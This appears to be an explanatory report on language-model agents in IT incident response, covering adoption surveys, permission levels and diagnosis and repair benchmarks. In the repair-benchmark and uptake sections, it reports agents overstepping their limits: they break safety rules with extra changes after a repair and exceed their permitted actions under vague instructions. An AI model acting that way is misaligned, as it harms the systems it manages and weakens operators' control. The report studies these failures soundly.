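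The tool saved the engineer a search but chose the wrong change. Similarly, in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates Claude as superhuman at reading logs and traces (records of a request's path through a system) but finds that it still confuses correlation with causation. Looking at recent changes is a sensible start, though. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of serious incidents.

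A firm can let the tool do more or less of this work:

| Permission | What the tool does by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Collects logs and groups related alerts | Diagnose and repair |
| Suggest | Also ranks causes and drafts a fix | Choose a fix and carry it out |
| Act on approval | Also carries out the fix once someone agrees | Approve each action |
| Act within limits | Takes listed actions, such as restarting a server | Write the list and review the results |
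| Act freely | Takes any action its account allows | Set goals and review the results |

The tool in the example acted once it had approval. In November, Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring software, announced agents that act only within limits the team sets. Ordinary scripts have restarted crashed servers for decades, so a highly automated firm may not use language models at all.

This workflow also depends on an alert firing and someone taking it seriously. NeuBird's *2026 State of Production Reliability and AI Adoption* (2026), a vendor survey of more than 1,000 operations professionals, found that 78% had experienced at least one incident in which no alert fired and customers noticed the problem first.

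### What the 20% figure measures

In its 2026 survey, Stack Overflow found that 20% of people who develop with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, while 67% use it to generate code in familiar areas and 61% to debug. The company's summary omits the wording of the question and the number of people who answered it. The summary describes what developers "primarily" do with AI, so the 20% may leave out people who only occasionally use it on production systems.

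The survey's 20% figure doesn't support Stack Overflow's conclusion that AI "gets shown the door" once code reaches production, because many developers never work on live systems. If only 300 of 1,000 developers did such work and 200 of them used AI for it, the survey would report 20%, even though two thirds of the developers who could use AI this way already did. The real share of developers who work on live systems could be much higher, in which case the 20% would be a sign of caution.

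A survey of developers can also miss the people who do most of this work. Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) draws on a July and August 2025 survey of 418 people in reliability roles. Of these, 18% said their organisation had deployed AI agents and another 38% said it planned to within a year, though the question wasn't limited to operations. Only 22% said their team used AI to detect when a service was slowing down.

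Almost three quarters were at least somewhat comfortable with AI suggestions during an incident, but the answers varied with rank:

| Answer | Staff who manage nobody | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI suggestions in an incident | 64% | 86% |
| AI has reduced repetitive manual work | 38% | 60% |

The staff's answers are probably the better guide to daily work, since directors seldom handle incidents themselves. People who are comfortable with a tool's suggestions may still not let it carry them out.

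*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software. It found that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. The headline of Riverbed's announcement, reprinted as The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), states instead that 77% "require" approval. This is a stronger claim, because a company can hesitate to let AI act without approval and still allow it. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports that people with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI.

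Companies in Riverbed's survey say 19% of their IT operations are automated, but this may include ordinary scripts. Overall, the surveys suggest that many operations teams accept AI's advice and far fewer let it act alone. The surveys don't reliably measure what share of operations staff use a language model.

### From written suggestions to agents

Microsoft was one of the first large operators to report on language models for incidents. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the company's study of GPT models found that they could suggest plausible causes and repairs directly from incident data. Later systems such as RCAgent let the model fetch data with tools as it worked. *InfraBench* (2026) describes the early industry studies as narrow predictions on private incident records. Outsiders couldn't repeat these studies, and suggesting a plausible cause doesn't show that a model can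 produce a working repair.

The large cloud companies have since turned the idea into products. Tian and colleagues list Amazon's DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, both from 2025. In December 2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) described agents that help smaller teams find root causes and patch faster, a more modest role than the headline suggests.

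Operators' own evaluations are often small. At Westermo, a maker of network equipment, engineers have to inspect several sources by hand when nightly tests fail. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues built a tool that searches for the causes (*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, 2026). They had six practitioners judge its reports on two real failures, and ran it 120 times to measure its cost, speed and consistency. Such a study can show whether engineers find the reports useful, but two failures are too few to estimate how often the tool is right.

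### Benchmarks of diagnosis

A benchmark tests every model on the same incidents, whose true causes are known. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) contains 335 failures from three companies' systems, with 68 GB of logs, measurements and traces. The model has to identify which component failed, why and when. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the model is given the correct half-hour to search, which still holds about 2 GB of data. The model gets full marks only if every requested detail is correct, with the time accurate to within a minute.

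The best agent solved 11.3% of the failures in January 2025, a score people still quote although it is long out of date. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* gives 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gopal and Krishnan cite the RCAFlow system, which solved between 34% and 47%, depending on the company. Newer models have overtaken the ones behind these two later results, so today's best agents would probably score higher.

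Agents resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios in IBM's ITBench benchmark, according to Jha et al.'s *ITBench*. Artificial Analysis and IBM introduced a new version in May 2026, on which every leading model scored below 50% (*ITBench-AA*, 2026). The agent reads a saved snapshot of an incident and names the components responsible. To score well, it must find all of them without blaming others. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 56.2%, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. The rise from 11.4% to 56.2% overstates progress, because agents in the new version only have to diagnose incidents, not resolve them.

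An agent may also reach a correct diagnosis by a lucky guess. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *OpenRCA 2.0* that older datasets label only the cause, not the path from cause to symptom, so an agent can succeed by matching patterns. The engineer at the online shop needs that path to judge whether a proposed fix makes sense.

The tool with the highest overall score may not be the best choice for a firm's particular system. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn of this in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, which examined three families of benchmarks covering 11 systems.

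### Benchmarks of repair

Repair is harder to test, because the agent needs a running system to change. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has 20 repair tasks, including faults in real software for online shops and business administration. The agent has an hour to find and repair the fault while simulated users keep the system busy. It passes only if the service stays healthy for three minutes after the agent stops, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault, and nothing off limits has changed.

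The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% across its settings and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. Letting models reason for longer made little difference. The eight models with five effort settings passed 39% of the time on average at the lowest setting and 44% at the highest.

The agents usually started well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs they made every change in the reference solution, but 41% of those runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog was still clearing. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, often by making another change after the repair. At the online shop, for example, an agent could restore the limit of 200 connections and then raise it to 5,000, which might overload the database.

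*SRE-Marathon*, by Tian and colleagues, tests agents on many more faults at once. About 60 faults arrive within an hour, with around six active at any time. The agent runs every two minutes and has to work out which alerts come from the same fault. Each fault is worth up to three points, one each for grouping its alerts, locating it and repairing it, and the total is scaled to 100. The best method scored 41.3, almost entirely from grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active.

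One of the ten methods used fixed rules and no language model. It scored 33.5, higher than eight of the other nine methods with either model they used. The best method also used rules to group the alerts, and used a model only for the diagnosis and repair plan. A firm with good rules for its common faults may therefore gain more by adding a model to them than by replacing them with one.

Most firms would see better results than these. The schedule is deliberately heavier than a normal hour, each fault lasts only four to twelve minutes, and Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They note that agents have repaired up to 78.5% of faults on *SREGym* (2026), where they typically deal with one fault at a time. An agent that does well when faults are infrequent could therefore still fail when several occur at once, which is when engineers most need help.

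### Why uptake may be slower

One explanation is that a wrong action can be hard to undo. Agents do take wrong actions. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still got an invalid repair, and another in which agents with vague instructions overstepped their limits in more than half of runs. In a third, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. But many repairs are easy to reverse. The shop can change its connection limit back in seconds, whereas customer data that an agent deletes may be lost permanently. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a better reason to forbid deletions than to forbid every action.

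Repairs are also hard to test beforehand. A developer can run the postcode tests before merging, but the connection fault appeared only under Friday evening traffic, which a test copy of the shop won't have. Firms can practise by causing small failures on purpose, but in Catchpoint's survey 34% had never done so on a live system and only 17% did so regularly. This lack of practice may hold back AI use, but that is conjecture. Catchpoint asked the same people about AI agents, so it could check whether organisations that rehearse failures also adopt agents sooner.

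A third explanation, that the knowledge needed for a diagnosis is scattered or unwritten, has the best experimental evidence. Gopal and Krishnan gave a model the same evidence with and without rules about which measurements point to which fault. They had extracted the rules from past incidents on a sister system. The model solved 28 of 78 cases with the rules and 11 without them. RCAFlow's scores fell from 34–47% to 10–16% without its knowledge base. Telling the model to follow a fixed five-step procedure didn't help.

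Many firms lack such knowledge in a usable form. In Riverbed's survey, only 17% could see their networks, applications, devices and cloud services in one place. In an undated survey described by APMdigest, 54% named poor documentation as an obstacle to automating incident response. The experiments show that the tools perform worse without this knowledge. It is a reasonable inference, but still an inference, that firms use them less for this reason.

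The fourth explanation is that companies tightly restrict access rights. Security and compliance concerns ranked first among the obstacles in Riverbed's survey. But strict access may be a result of distrust as much as a cause of low use. Pogorelec reports that 51% of companies lacked enough oversight of how well their agents performed. Such a company has good reason to withhold access, and would probably still hesitate to grant it if its security rules allowed more.

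Access is also less of an obstacle when a tool advises than when it acts, because it can read logs without permission to change anything. Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs recommends read-only access during incidents. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), she argues that if a tool has enough power to change a system usefully, that power is probably dangerous too.

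Even read-only tools can do harm, since Long adds that bad AI predictions hurt people's performance much more than good ones help it. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves the engineer 10 minutes and a wrong one costs 30. If p is the share of correct diagnoses, the tool breaks even when:

10 × p = 30 × (1 − p), so p = 75%

These times are invented, and an engineer who spots a wrong answer quickly loses much less time. But if the estimates are about right for a particular team, a tool with 60% accuracy would lengthen the average incident by six minutes, and the team would be right not to use it yet.
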